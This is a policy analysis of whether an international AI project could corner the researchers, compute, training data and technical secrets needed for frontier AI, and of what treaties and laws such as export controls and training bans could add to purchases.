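Research also makes up a small share of these companies' job openings. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found in March that research made up 12 per cent of open jobs at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI, while sales and related work made up 31 and 28 per cent. OpenAI's 21 openings in chip development were 3 per cent of its total, which implies about 700 openings, perhaps 50 of them in research. The number of hires may differ, since one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none.

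Paying 2,400 researchers $10 million a year each would cost $24 billion, or 3 per cent of the $800 billion needed to buy four-fifths of a year's new chips and data centres. A group of rich countries could easily afford the salaries. But the project could hire most of these researchers and still leave the few hundred that a rival needs.

### Where they come from and where they work

The now-closed think tank MacroPolo traced the careers of NeurIPS authors in 2019 and 2022, and The Economist did the same for 2025. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports the results for the earlier years.

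| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | nearly half | half |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | no figure | 12% |
| Working at American institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |

A project that included the United States and all its allies but left out China would therefore start with more than a third of these researchers beyond its reach. That share is growing, because Chinese graduates increasingly stay in China. The proportion of authors with a first degree from China who were working or studying there rose from about a third in 2019 to 68 per cent in 2025.

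The conference probably exaggerates China's share of the people who can build frontier models. According to The Economist, Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion and Chinese companies tend to publish their methods, while many of America's best researchers work at secretive companies. Even so, China has enough people to train a strong model without anyone from abroad. None of the core contributors to DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that surprised competitors in January 2025, had a degree from outside China. A project that hired everyone at the leading American companies would have hired none of that team.

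The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026). A project based there would depend more heavily on people who had already arrived. Some other likely members have many researchers for their size. Switzerland and Singapore lead the world with about 110 top AI authors and inventors per 100,000 inhabitants, and interface finds the EU's highest concentrations of frontier talent in Germany and the Netherlands.

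### Could a project without America call researchers home?

Abecassis and colleagues think a partnership of middle-sized countries could recruit a large share of the world's leading researchers, perhaps a majority. Their main evidence is that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

The list contains the 100 most-cited people with the tag "machine learning" on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, as of 25 October 2025. A researcher counts towards the 87 if either condition holds, so the figure includes a German who has worked in San Francisco for twenty years and an American who teaches in Toronto. It doesn't show how many of the 87 live in countries that might join, or how many come from countries such as Iran or Russia that probably would not.

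Citations are also a poor guide to who can train a frontier model today. They build up over decades, which favours senior people, and they also favour people who wrote a popular textbook or software tool. A 28-year-old engineer who knows how to keep a training run going on 100,000 chips may have hardly any, especially if her employer doesn't let her publish. Researchers choose their own tags on Google Scholar, and some have no profile.

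Even the people on the list might not move. *Voices of Innovation*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that 87 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States who had been born or educated abroad were still at American institutions in September 2022. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who were working in the United States in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still there, ten had gone to China and three had gone elsewhere.

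If all of Abecassis and colleagues' 87 researchers were in America and left at the same rate as the Chinese researchers, 11 would have moved after six years, and not all to the partnership. A well-funded project might do better. But most of the Chinese researchers stayed despite strong reasons to leave, including visa delays, suspicion of espionage and a fast-growing industry at home.

The few who did go home made a large difference. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models many American start-ups now use. Another founded a company, two became leaders at large technology firms and five became professors at top Chinese universities. Even if a project kept nine-tenths of its Chinese researchers, one of those who left could found a rival.

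MacAskill's plan avoids much of this problem because the United States would be a member. The project would only need to persuade researchers to stay in their jobs after their employer changed, rather than move overseas.

### Why extra money raises pay before it raises numbers

New researchers take years to train, so a project would at first mostly bid up the pay of people already in the field.

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used survey data on wages and found that American government spending on research and development significantly raised the pay of scientists in other fields. The increases were largest in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Since the supply of scientists responded little to pay, a significant part of the money went into higher wages for work that would have happened anyway.

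Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well research policy works might be 30 to 50 per cent too high. A programme estimated to produce $130–150 million of extra research, for example, might produce only $100 million. Pay also rose at companies that received no government money, so they did less research. Most governments would not want this side effect, but a project trying to corner researchers would benefit from it.

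The price rule used earlier for chips can also show roughly how hiring would affect researchers' pay. Suppose there are 100 leading researchers, the elasticity of supply is 0.1 and the elasticity of other employers' demand is 0.5. A project that wanted to add 30 researchers would push pay up by about 50 per cent. The higher pay would bring in five people from retirement or neighbouring fields, and the other 25 would come from competitors. These elasticities are invented, but a low elasticity of supply is realistic for researchers in the short run. Hiring is therefore a poor way to speed up AI research as a whole, though it is a fairly good way to slow down rivals.

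Each new researcher costs more if the project already employs many. Suppose it pays 500 researchers $2 million each and has to offer $3 million to attract another 100. The newcomers cost $300 million. If the existing staff demand the same pay, they cost another $500 million, so each newcomer in effect costs $8 million. The project could refuse to raise the existing staff's pay, but they might then leave.

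Members would also need to avoid bidding against each other. Wilson's *Beggar Thy Neighbor?* studied tax credits for research in American states between 1981 and 2004. When a state made research 1 per cent cheaper, research there rose by about 2.5 per cent in the long run, but nearly all the increase came from other states. If ten countries each built a national AI institute with generous salaries, they might similarly spend most of their money hiring from one another.

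### Meta's recruitment drive

Meta made the most expensive recent attempt to reach the frontier of AI by hiring. It had plenty of money and chips, but its Llama 4 models had disappointed people. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, which supplied training data to other developers, and then put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

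Reports disagree about what Meta offered. OpenAI's Sam Altman spoke of signing bonuses of $100 million. According to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, Andrew Bosworth, a senior Meta executive, told staff that $100 million was the total pay for some new hires, and *Wired* reported that it covered the first year of longer deals. Later reports described packages of up to $300 million over four years, which Meta disputes. The largest figure is for Andrew Tulloch, who reportedly got $1.5 billion over six years, according to The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026).

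These offers attracted some well-known people. Fortune (2025) named four researchers who left OpenAI for Meta in June, including Jiahui Yu, who had led its perception team. The Verge put the total from OpenAI at up to ten, which is about 2 per cent of the number who worked on GPT-5, released that August. Meta may have gained a lot from these hires, but it did not come close to hiring most of OpenAI's staff.

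*Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* describes how other employers responded by hiring from Meta and from each other, which pushed pay up further. Some researchers refused Meta's offers and told The Verge that money was not enough. Many were already rich and could find another job whenever they liked.

The first departures from Meta's superintelligence lab attracted more attention than they deserved. The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025) reported that Avi Verma and Ethan Knight had returned to OpenAI within a month. But according to *What’s really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* (2025), which summarises The Verge's reporting, Knight was the only one to leave the core team. Verma and another recruit, Rishabh Agarwal, apparently never started there.

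In November Meta lost a more important researcher, Yann LeCun, who had been its chief AI scientist for 12 years. He left after the company told him to report to Wang. "You don't tell a researcher what to do," he said later. He raised $1 billion for a new company in Paris and hired almost all its founding team from Meta's research organisation. Meta had also cut about 600 research and infrastructure jobs in October. So as Meta brought in new people, it lost many others elsewhere in the company, some through its own cuts.

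In April 2026, ten months after the Scale deal, Meta's new division released its first model, Muse Spark. Meta had not taken the lead, and another model it was developing did worse than Google's Gemini in some internal tests. Abecassis and colleagues had blamed Meta's earlier trouble partly on a shortage of leading researchers. Muse Spark suggests that hiring can fix such a shortage, at least in a company that already has about a million H100-equivalents.

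Meta also reportedly offered about $1 billion for Thinking Machines Lab, a small company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. When she refused, Meta hired five of her founding team. Three others went back to OpenAI and one joined xAI, but the company carried on with a new technical head, Soumith Chintala, who had come from Meta. If a start-up can survive losing nine of its founding team, an international project would have to keep hiring the replacements too. Investors can also fund a new start-up faster than governments can agree a budget.

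### What else could a project offer?

A project could give each researcher far more computing power than most employers can, which matters to people who want to test ideas at large scale because they have few places to do it. If the new European laboratory hired 100 researchers, its planned 11,400 chips would give each of them 114. If half of OpenAI's compute was for research and model development at the end of 2025, and 483 people shared that half, each had about 1,800 H100-equivalents. A project that merged the leading developers could match that, and one that also bought most new chips could soon offer several times as much.

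The purpose of the work might also attract some researchers. Abecassis and colleagues expect an open, democratically governed project to appeal to many of them, as long as it also offers good pay and very large computers. That is plausible for researchers who already worry about how companies develop AI. But many of them would also worry about a government monopoly, and might consider a single project with no competitors more dangerous.

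Visas are a cheaper way to attract researchers than salaries. Sheehan and Zhuang describe Chinese researchers in America who waited so long for renewals that they didn't know whether they could finish their degrees. A project whose members gave its staff and their families permanent residence straight away would remove that uncertainty. The Economist's interviews suggest that visas can't address every reason for leaving, as researchers who had returned to China often mentioned being close to family.

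Contracts can stop staff from moving to a rival too soon. Google DeepMind has some employees sign non-compete terms that keep them out of rival companies for six to twelve months on full pay, according to The Next Web. Compute at the frontier grows almost fourfold a year, so much of what a researcher knows will be out of date after twelve months. However, most of the researchers are in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have their headquarters. The state refuses to enforce most non-compete terms, so the United States would probably need a new federal law to make them binding there.

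Hausenloy and colleagues would bar people who leave MAGIC from similar work for more than a year. Members could also limit foreign travel or forbid their citizens to work for outside projects, as MacAskill imagines America's allies doing. These measures might keep people who had already joined, but some researchers would turn the job down because they might never be able to work on frontier AI anywhere else. Others might leave the field or the country before the rules took effect.

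Without such limits, researchers can take what they know to an excluded country. Yao Shunyu, a top researcher at OpenAI, moved to the Chinese company Tencent, according to KrASIA.

### What would put researchers off

A project that handled dangerous systems would need strict secrecy. Scientists who built careers on published papers would have to stop publishing. They might not know how the rest of the model worked if the project followed Brundage's suggestion to divide algorithmic secrets among teams. Leading companies already keep a good deal secret, so these restrictions would be a smaller change for their staff than for professors.

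Security checks could exclude many of the people the project most needed. About 35 per cent of NeurIPS authors at American institutions have a first degree from China, the same share as have one from the United States. According to a leaked list, half of the original staff of Meta's new division came from China. Of the 483 contributors to GPT-5, about 72 (15 per cent) had at least one Chinese degree. If the project refused to clear these researchers, its rivals could hire them, and some would probably be angry enough to go.

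Ordinary government salaries would not attract most of the leading researchers. China's Qiming Plan, which tries to bring scientists home, offers more than 700,000 yuan ($100,000), along with research grants and help with housing. In the summer of 2025, newspapers reported Meta pay packages of up to $75 million a year. A project could pay more by employing its staff outside the civil service, as many public bodies do, but voters might object to their taxes making researchers so rich. Governments also can't offer shares that may multiply in value, unless they let a company run the project, as Belfield's partnership would.

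A project that absorbed every leading employer would have a near-monopsony on researchers and could hold down their pay. Researchers would know this when the merger was proposed. The Next Web reports that OpenAI retains 67 per cent of its researchers and DeepMind 78 per cent, even though both pay extremely well. A merged project would probably lose a larger share in its first year, when researchers who disliked the merger could still leave for a start-up.

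### Why particle physicists go to CERN

CERN comes close to cornering a scientific profession, although it has never tried to. It employs only a few thousand people, but more than 10,000 other scientists use its machines, and universities and institutes in their own countries pay most of them. They come because no other collider reaches energies as high as the Large Hadron Collider's.

Competitors also dropped out. The United States cancelled a collider larger than CERN's in 1993 because of its cost. In 2011 it shut down the Tevatron, its most powerful remaining collider, after CERN's had become more powerful. American physicists then joined experiments in Geneva, and CERN did not have to outbid their universities.

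An AI project with the only large collection of chips might attract researchers the way CERN attracts physicists. But CERN's physicists can stay at their universities, its founding treaty requires it to publish its results and stay out of military work, and private companies don't make billions from running colliders. Frontier developers already own or rent very large computing clusters, so an AI project would have to take those away or build much bigger ones before it had anything like CERN's appeal.

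### How far can people make up for missing chips?

The value of hiring rivals' researchers depends on whether researchers or chips are holding AI research back. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ. It is the percentage by which companies raise their compute per researcher when researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute. One input can replace the other fairly easily if σ is above 1, but each is of little use without the other if σ is below 1.

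The standard formula is the constant-elasticity production function, where *K* is research compute, *L* is the work of researchers and γ is the weight on compute:

research output = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Suppose both weights are one half and a rival has one unit of each input, so its output is 1. The project then takes away 90 per cent of the rival's compute. If σ is 2, the exponent inside the brackets is ½. The square root of 0.1 is 0.32, the average of 0.32 and 1 is 0.66, and squaring that gives 0.43, so the rival keeps 43 per cent of its research output. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, so 0.1 becomes 10. The average of 10 and 1 is 5.5, and one divided by 5.5 is 0.18, so the rival keeps 18 per cent.

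| σ | Output left after losing 90% of compute | Researchers needed to restore full output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43% | 2.8 times as many |
| 1 | 32% | 10 times as many |
| 0.5 | 18% | No number is enough |

With σ at 0.5, even an unlimited supply of researchers would raise the rival's output only from 18 to 20 per cent. Because the weights are equal, a rival that instead lost 90 per cent of its researchers and kept all its chips would be left with the same 43, 32 or 18 per cent of its output.

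Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over those years, and the increase in compute per employee that resulted gave an estimate of 2.58. At that value, if wages doubled relative to the price of compute, a company would use about six times as much compute per employee.

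They then tried another version of the model, in which researchers need a certain number of near-frontier experiments. An algorithm that suits a small AI model may not suit a large one, so a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the latest AI models, and each experiment becomes more expensive as those models grow. This version gave an estimate of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

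If the weights are equal, the rival in the example would keep about 46 per cent of its output under the first estimate and about 10 per cent under the second (taking σ as zero). It could run more experiments by using smaller models, but it would then be further from the frontier and might learn less about how to reach it.

Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. They have 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, because they had that ratio only for OpenAI in 2024. The second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed, since the assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments each company could run. A project planning to cut off rivals' chips therefore can't rely on either figure.

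### Are people still the scarce input?

So far this section has considered only human researchers, but AI systems now do part of the work. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1 per cent. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026) concludes that the productivity gains from automating research are not yet large enough to set off an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

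How quickly human researchers stop mattering depends on which tasks AI can't do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that if AI agents help with only some parts of research, a shortage of people for the other parts can slow all of it, and each additional agent contributes less. During this period the remaining researchers might become more valuable, because each one's decisions would direct much more work. A project that hired them could then slow its rivals more than it could today.

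That advantage would fade as AI took over the remaining tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models progress partly as a fall in the share of tasks that only people can do. If that share got close to zero, researchers would no longer be a separate input. A company's research workforce would be the AI researchers it could run, and their number would depend on its chips and how efficient its software is.

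In the earlier example, a rival that lost 90 per cent of its compute still had all its researchers. If its researchers were AI systems running on the same chips, it would lose 90 per cent of them as well. Under Whitfill and Wu's formula, its research output would then also fall by 90 per cent, whatever the value of σ. Hiring more people could not make up the difference, because by assumption AI would already be doing their work.

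The rival might still catch up by finding ways to run each AI researcher on fewer chips. That might not be enough, because the AI researchers would also need chips for their experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calls the evidence mixed. The limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody yet knows whether they do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves experiments out of its model.

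A project founded in the next year or two would still need to keep a large share of the developers' present staff, and it could do real damage to a rival by hiring a few of its best people. If negotiations to set up the project took ten years, the people it had planned to recruit might by then matter much less than the chips.

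## Can data and technical knowledge be cornered?

Any number of developers can use the same text or training method at once, which isn't true of a chip. Economists call goods like texts and training methods non-rival, and a buyer can't corner them just by holding most of them.

An international AI project could corner the market on data only by withholding data that rivals could neither copy nor replace. In the earlier example, a courier firm with 95 of a town's 100 vans left too few for anyone else to run a service. If it held 95 of the town's 100 street maps instead, a rival could photocopy one of the other five. To keep the map from rivals, the firm would have to hold every copy and stop anyone from drawing a new one.

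### Which data could a project withhold?

| Kind of data or knowledge | Who has it now | How well could a project withhold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Anyone who has copied it | Hardly at all |
| Licensed archives | Publishers and the developers they have sold licences to | Only what no rival has already copied |
| Expert-written tasks and training environments | Data companies and their customers | Particular items well, but rivals can order similar ones |
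| Unpublished training methods | Frontier developers | For a while |
| Users' interactions | Companies with popular products | Well, but rivals with users collect their own |
| State-held records | Governments | Very well in member countries |

Website owners can block new copying, but developers keep the copies they already have. A publisher can license its archive to every developer, so a project that wanted exclusive access would have to pay the publisher enough to replace all the sales it gave up. Even then, developers with an earlier licence would already have trained on the archive.

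Data from users' interactions is easier to withhold because it never leaves the company that collects it. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) say this data allowed Cursor and Windsurf, two makers of programming tools, to train competitive models without a big developer's resources. Google can see how hundreds of millions of people use its documents and spreadsheets, and it has made products such as Gmail harder for outsiders to copy. A project that merged the leading developers would inherit their data, as far as privacy law allowed. If it then dropped their customers to free up chips for research, it would stop collecting new data from them.

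Governments could give a project medical, tax and court records that no company could buy. Nobody knows how much these records would improve a frontier model, and many voters would object to sharing them. Excluded countries also have their own records.

### The price of exclusive data

Developers now spend heavily on training environments, which are simulated workplaces where an AI system attempts tasks and receives a score. An environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program, with tasks such as building a sales table. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and the start-ups that supply them, and report that contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack might cost $300,000.

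Two founders independently told Kourabi and Patel that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. That is about what you would expect if a seller could otherwise sell the same environment to four or five developers. Exclusive deals are already common. Kourabi and Patel also report that Anthropic is often the first customer of new environment companies and signs exclusive contracts with them.

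A project could easily afford these prices. Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. Five times that, $5 billion, is less than 1 per cent of the cost of buying most of a year's new chips. But an exclusive contract covers only the environment the seller has built, and a rival can pay someone else to build another. Most sellers are start-ups with fewer than 20 employees, so new ones can appear quickly.

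Rivals can also make tasks from public material. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated process that turned 450,000 public code changes into 21,336 usable programming tasks. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Ordering that many at the usual price of $200–2,000 each would have cost $5–49 million. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that training on each task uses about $2,400 of compute, so compute would probably cost a rival more than the tasks.

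Members could also forbid their data companies to serve excluded countries. Kourabi and Patel believe that the American company Surge sells to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, and that access to environments greatly improved their recent models. A ban might therefore seriously hurt these developers at first, but Chinese investors are already trying to set up cheaper suppliers in China.

### What happened when Meta bought into Scale AI

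Meta's deal with Scale AI in June 2025 gives some idea of what happens when one developer buys into a supplier that its rivals also use. Scale hired people to write and grade training data for Google, OpenAI, Meta and others. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reported that Meta's $14.3 billion stake came without voting rights. According to a source cited in Newcomer's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang in the Driver's Seat With Meta Deal*, Meta would pass its votes to Wang, Scale's chief executive, and Scale's investors would receive the money as a dividend. Scale remained independent but expected to do much more business with Meta, Fortune (2025) reported, and a small group of its staff followed Wang to Meta.

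Google was Scale's largest customer and had planned to pay it about $200 million that year. Within two days of the announcement, Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025) reported that Google intended to leave and had already talked to other suppliers. About a week after the deal, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was also phasing out its work with Scale. The deal may not have been the cause, because OpenAI had decided to pull back months earlier, according to heise online's *After Meta entry*. Microsoft was also considering leaving.

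Customers had good reason to worry, because a developer's orders for training data show what it is trying to teach its models. The Information suggested that some customers might fear Scale would pass those plans to Meta.

Other suppliers quickly took on the work. ARPU reports that Labelbox's chief executive expected hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue, and that demand from leading developers for another supplier, Handshake, tripled "overnight". Both companies had an interest in reporting high demand, but Kourabi and Patel also found that, by January 2026, several leading developers had mostly stopped using Scale. They counted more than 35 new companies selling environments and put Surge's annual revenue at close to $1 billion. Scale's revenue in 2024 was $870 million according to Verdict, or over $1.4 billion according to Kourabi and Patel.

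Meta paid about 70 times what Google had planned to spend with Scale in 2025, and Google switched to other suppliers. Meta may not have intended to deny anyone data, since it also wanted to hire Wang. But if a project bought a data supplier to deny others data, the supplier's customers would probably leave in the same way. SK Hynix's customers can't leave as easily, because a new memory factory takes years to build, while a new data company mainly needs software and people to write the tasks. Quality might suffer for a while, since Barber and Denain's interviewees found it hard to expand quickly without letting standards slip.

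### How technical knowledge gets out

The most valuable ideas are probably already public. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of the efficiency gains it estimates, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two innovations: the Transformer, which is the design behind most of today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on. Google and DeepMind published both. An international project could keep its own work secret, but it could not make published ideas secret again.

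Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and non-compete terms only delay this. Others may rediscover a method without help, especially once they know it works. The bombing of Hiroshima, for example, showed every government that an atomic bomb was possible. After OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, DeepSeek seemed to catch up within months using less training compute.

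*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found that the best models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were probably only a few months apart. All three companies keep many of their methods secret, so either the secrets don't last long or they don't give much of an advantage.

A developer can also train its model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation. In an early example described by Epoch AI, a smaller model kept 97 per cent of the original's capabilities and took 3 per cent as much compute to train. Distillation mostly helps developers that are behind, because somebody has to train the stronger model first.

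This is awkward for a project that wants to sell access to its AI while keeping its methods secret. Under MacAskill's plan, countries that stop training frontier models would be rewarded with access, and their companies could collect the AI's answers in case the deal broke down. The project could look for customers who ask a suspicious number of questions, but a determined customer could spread the questions over many accounts.

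Theft could give outsiders the most at once. A trained model is a file of numbers, so a thief who copied it would skip both the research and the training run, and would need only enough chips to run the model. Soviet spies in the 1940s, by contrast, could bring home only methods for building an atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union still had to build its own factories.

### What secrecy would cost the project

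Dividing algorithmic secrets among teams, as Brundage suggests, would stop the teams from combining their ideas. If ten teams each found one improvement and kept it to themselves, nobody could test any of the 45 possible pairs. Researchers outside the project could not point out mistakes in work they never saw, including its safety research.

A project could publish nothing and keep reading everyone else's papers. But if it had absorbed most of the leading developers, there would be less good work to read, and the remaining outsiders might stop publishing in response. The loss could be large. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates that progress shared across the field cut the compute needed to reach a given test score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024.

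One study compared 809 language models' scores on a broad exam with the compute used to train them. At the frontier, compute explained 80–90 per cent of the differences in performance. Secret methods mattered more for smaller models, where some developers matched others' scores with about a sixtieth of the compute. The compute figures for some leading companies' models are outsiders' estimates, and the study leaves out reasoning models such as o1. Still, the results suggest that a project with most of the world's chips could lose some secrets and stay ahead.

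Some models also used compute about 41 times as efficiently as others from the same company, even after allowing for when each model came out. Specialisation may explain part of this, but developers probably don't fully understand what makes their own best models efficient. That would be a reason to let the project's researchers talk to each other.

### How long is a secret worth having?

A secret method loses value as rivals improve their own methods. Researchers usually measure that improvement by how much the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls each year. Two estimates from December 2025 give very different rates.

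Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combined the results of 38 tests into one capability score for each of 179 models. They assumed that

capability = *k* × log(compute) + *b*

where *k* is the benefit of extra compute and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, and got 0.168. Among the best models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year. The three families of Meta models gave 4, 5 and 20 when taken separately, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

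*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, tracks the smallest amount of compute that had reached each of several levels of ability to date. The median result is that this amount falls 16-fold each year, while an average with subjective weights gives about 60-fold. The paper's overall guess for the following year is a 20-fold fall, with an 80 per cent chance that the figure lies between 2 and 200.

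Estimates of how quickly training becomes more efficient can depend on very few models. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 matched xAI's Grok 4 about a month later with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, efficiency would improve 240-million-fold. In its newsletter, Epoch AI guesses that the yearly improvement is 10-fold, with a range of 2 to 50.

The two studies also measure somewhat different things. MIRI's measures how quickly followers catch up, which distillation can speed up, while Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models. MIRI's study is therefore the closer match for a project whose rivals could use its AI, and Ho and colleagues' for one whose rivals could not.

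If a secret makes training *g* times as efficient, rivals whose methods become *r* times as efficient each year will match that gain in log *g* ÷ log *r* years.

| Source of the estimate | Yearly improvement | A secret worth 3 times the compute lasts | A secret worth 10 times the compute lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier study of 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 12 months | 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 7 months | 15 months |
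| Epoch AI's guess | 10-fold | 6 months | 12 months |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 5 months | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 3 months | 7 months |

Most individual secrets would therefore stay valuable for months rather than years. These rates come from a period when ideas moved fairly freely between companies, so secrets might last longer if a project kept most new work from outsiders.

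A steady supply of new secrets would be more valuable than any single secret. Suppose the project's methods improve 6-fold a year and outsiders take two years to make the progress the project makes in one. After two years, outsiders are one year behind and need six times the project's compute to match its results. If the project's methods improve 20-fold a year, outsiders are still one year behind but need 20 times the compute. Faster progress makes each secret obsolete sooner, but it also increases the compute rivals need to make up for being behind, which is a particular problem for those short of chips.

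A shortage of chips might also make the secrets less useful to anyone who obtained them, because some of the gains depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that some improvements save more compute in larger training runs. In its experiments, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a small run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. The experiments were far smaller than frontier training runs, so the pattern may not hold for the largest models.

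Secrecy would help much less if the project wanted to stop others from ever building a system with a given level of ability. Suppose such a system takes a million H100-equivalents to train today. In two years, it would take about 28,000 at Ho and colleagues' rate of progress, or 2,500 at MIRI's overall guess of a 20-fold improvement a year. The seven countries behind the European laboratory already plan to lend it the equivalent of 11,400 chips.

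## What could treaties and laws do that purchases cannot?

Laws can bind companies that have sold the project nothing, whereas buying gives the project control only over what it has paid for. But a country's laws mostly apply only within its borders, and a treaty binds only the countries that join it.

### Four legal tools

The mildest tool is a priority order, which makes a company fill the government's order before anyone else's. Belfield expects the United States to rely mainly on the Defense Production Act, which works this way and interferes less with companies than nationalisation would. In the earlier example, a buyer who wanted 40 of 100 chips pushed the price up by 40 per cent and paid what 56 chips used to cost. If a priority order let the buyer pay the old price, the buyer would avoid that extra cost, and the others would bid among themselves for the other 60 chips.

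Under such an order, Nvidia would have to put the project ahead of its other customers for the chips that TSMC makes. The US government could not order TSMC's factories in Taiwan to make more of these chips, or SK Hynix's factories in South Korea to supply the memory for them. The Taiwanese and South Korean governments would have to do that under their own laws.

Export licences let a government choose which foreign buyers get chips. Only the few countries that make chips and chipmaking machines need to take part. Belfield points out that each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 makers worldwide, while many steps in the chip supply chain have one to three. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, and several allies have joined it.

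Belfield proposes eventually turning these controls into a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country could import large numbers of advanced chips only if it regulated frontier training to an agreed standard and accepted monitoring. Export licences do not restrict developers at home, and a country normally cannot use them to recover chips it has already exported. Belfield suggests adding a component that would slow or stop a chip unless its digital certificate was regularly renewed, which would make selling a chip abroad more like leasing it.

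Compulsory registration shows governments who owns the chips and where they are. A basic registry might need reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Consolidation also requires owners to keep their chips in places that inspectors can visit.

The strongest tool is exclusivity, a ban on large training runs outside the project. Belfield would try to get a similar result without a ban. Chipmakers would sell their newest chips first, and perhaps eventually only, to the partnership he proposes, which would pass them on to licensed companies once it had better ones. Other developers could still train smaller models.

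| Tool | What it compels | Where it applies | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority order | Suppliers serve the project first | The country that issues it | Rivals can use whatever is left |
| Export licence | Exporters refuse unapproved foreign buyers | Exports from the countries that impose it | Developers at home, and chips that other countries make |
| Registration or consolidation | Owners declare their chips or move them | Countries that adopt it | Chips that owners hide |
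| Training ban | Developers stay below a limit | Countries that adopt it | Countries that refuse to join |

### What MAGIC would ban

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a training limit of 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that chips carry out. That was low even in 2023, since GPT-4 had already used about 20 times as much. Members would therefore have to stop frontier development in their own countries immediately, not just prevent further advances.

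Each member would order cloud companies on its territory to refuse larger training runs. Hausenloy and colleagues think this would need no new monitoring within a country, because cloud companies already track the size of their customers' jobs. Their argument is less convincing for Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which mostly use their own or their parent companies' chips. A developer could also split a run among several cloud companies so that each saw only part of it. MAGIC would probably need its proposed directory of chips sooner than the plan suggests.

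*Taking control*, which Miotti first published shortly before the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, describes two limits on training. Only MAGIC could train systems above the higher limit. A company training a system between the two limits would first have to convince a regulator that it was safe, and companies below the lower limit could carry on as before. Governments would also prepare to halt dangerous systems in an emergency and would hold drills, such as taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

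In return, members would share MAGIC's scientific results, such as new medicines, and later the profits from more general systems. Not all of them would see its research. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that, for security reasons, the most advanced work may have to be limited to a few countries even if many join the ban. Countries that stayed out could face sanctions as well as export controls. Miotti hoped that most major AI powers would sign within a year of the summit, but no treaty was agreed in that time.

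### What members of Intelsat for AGI would agree to

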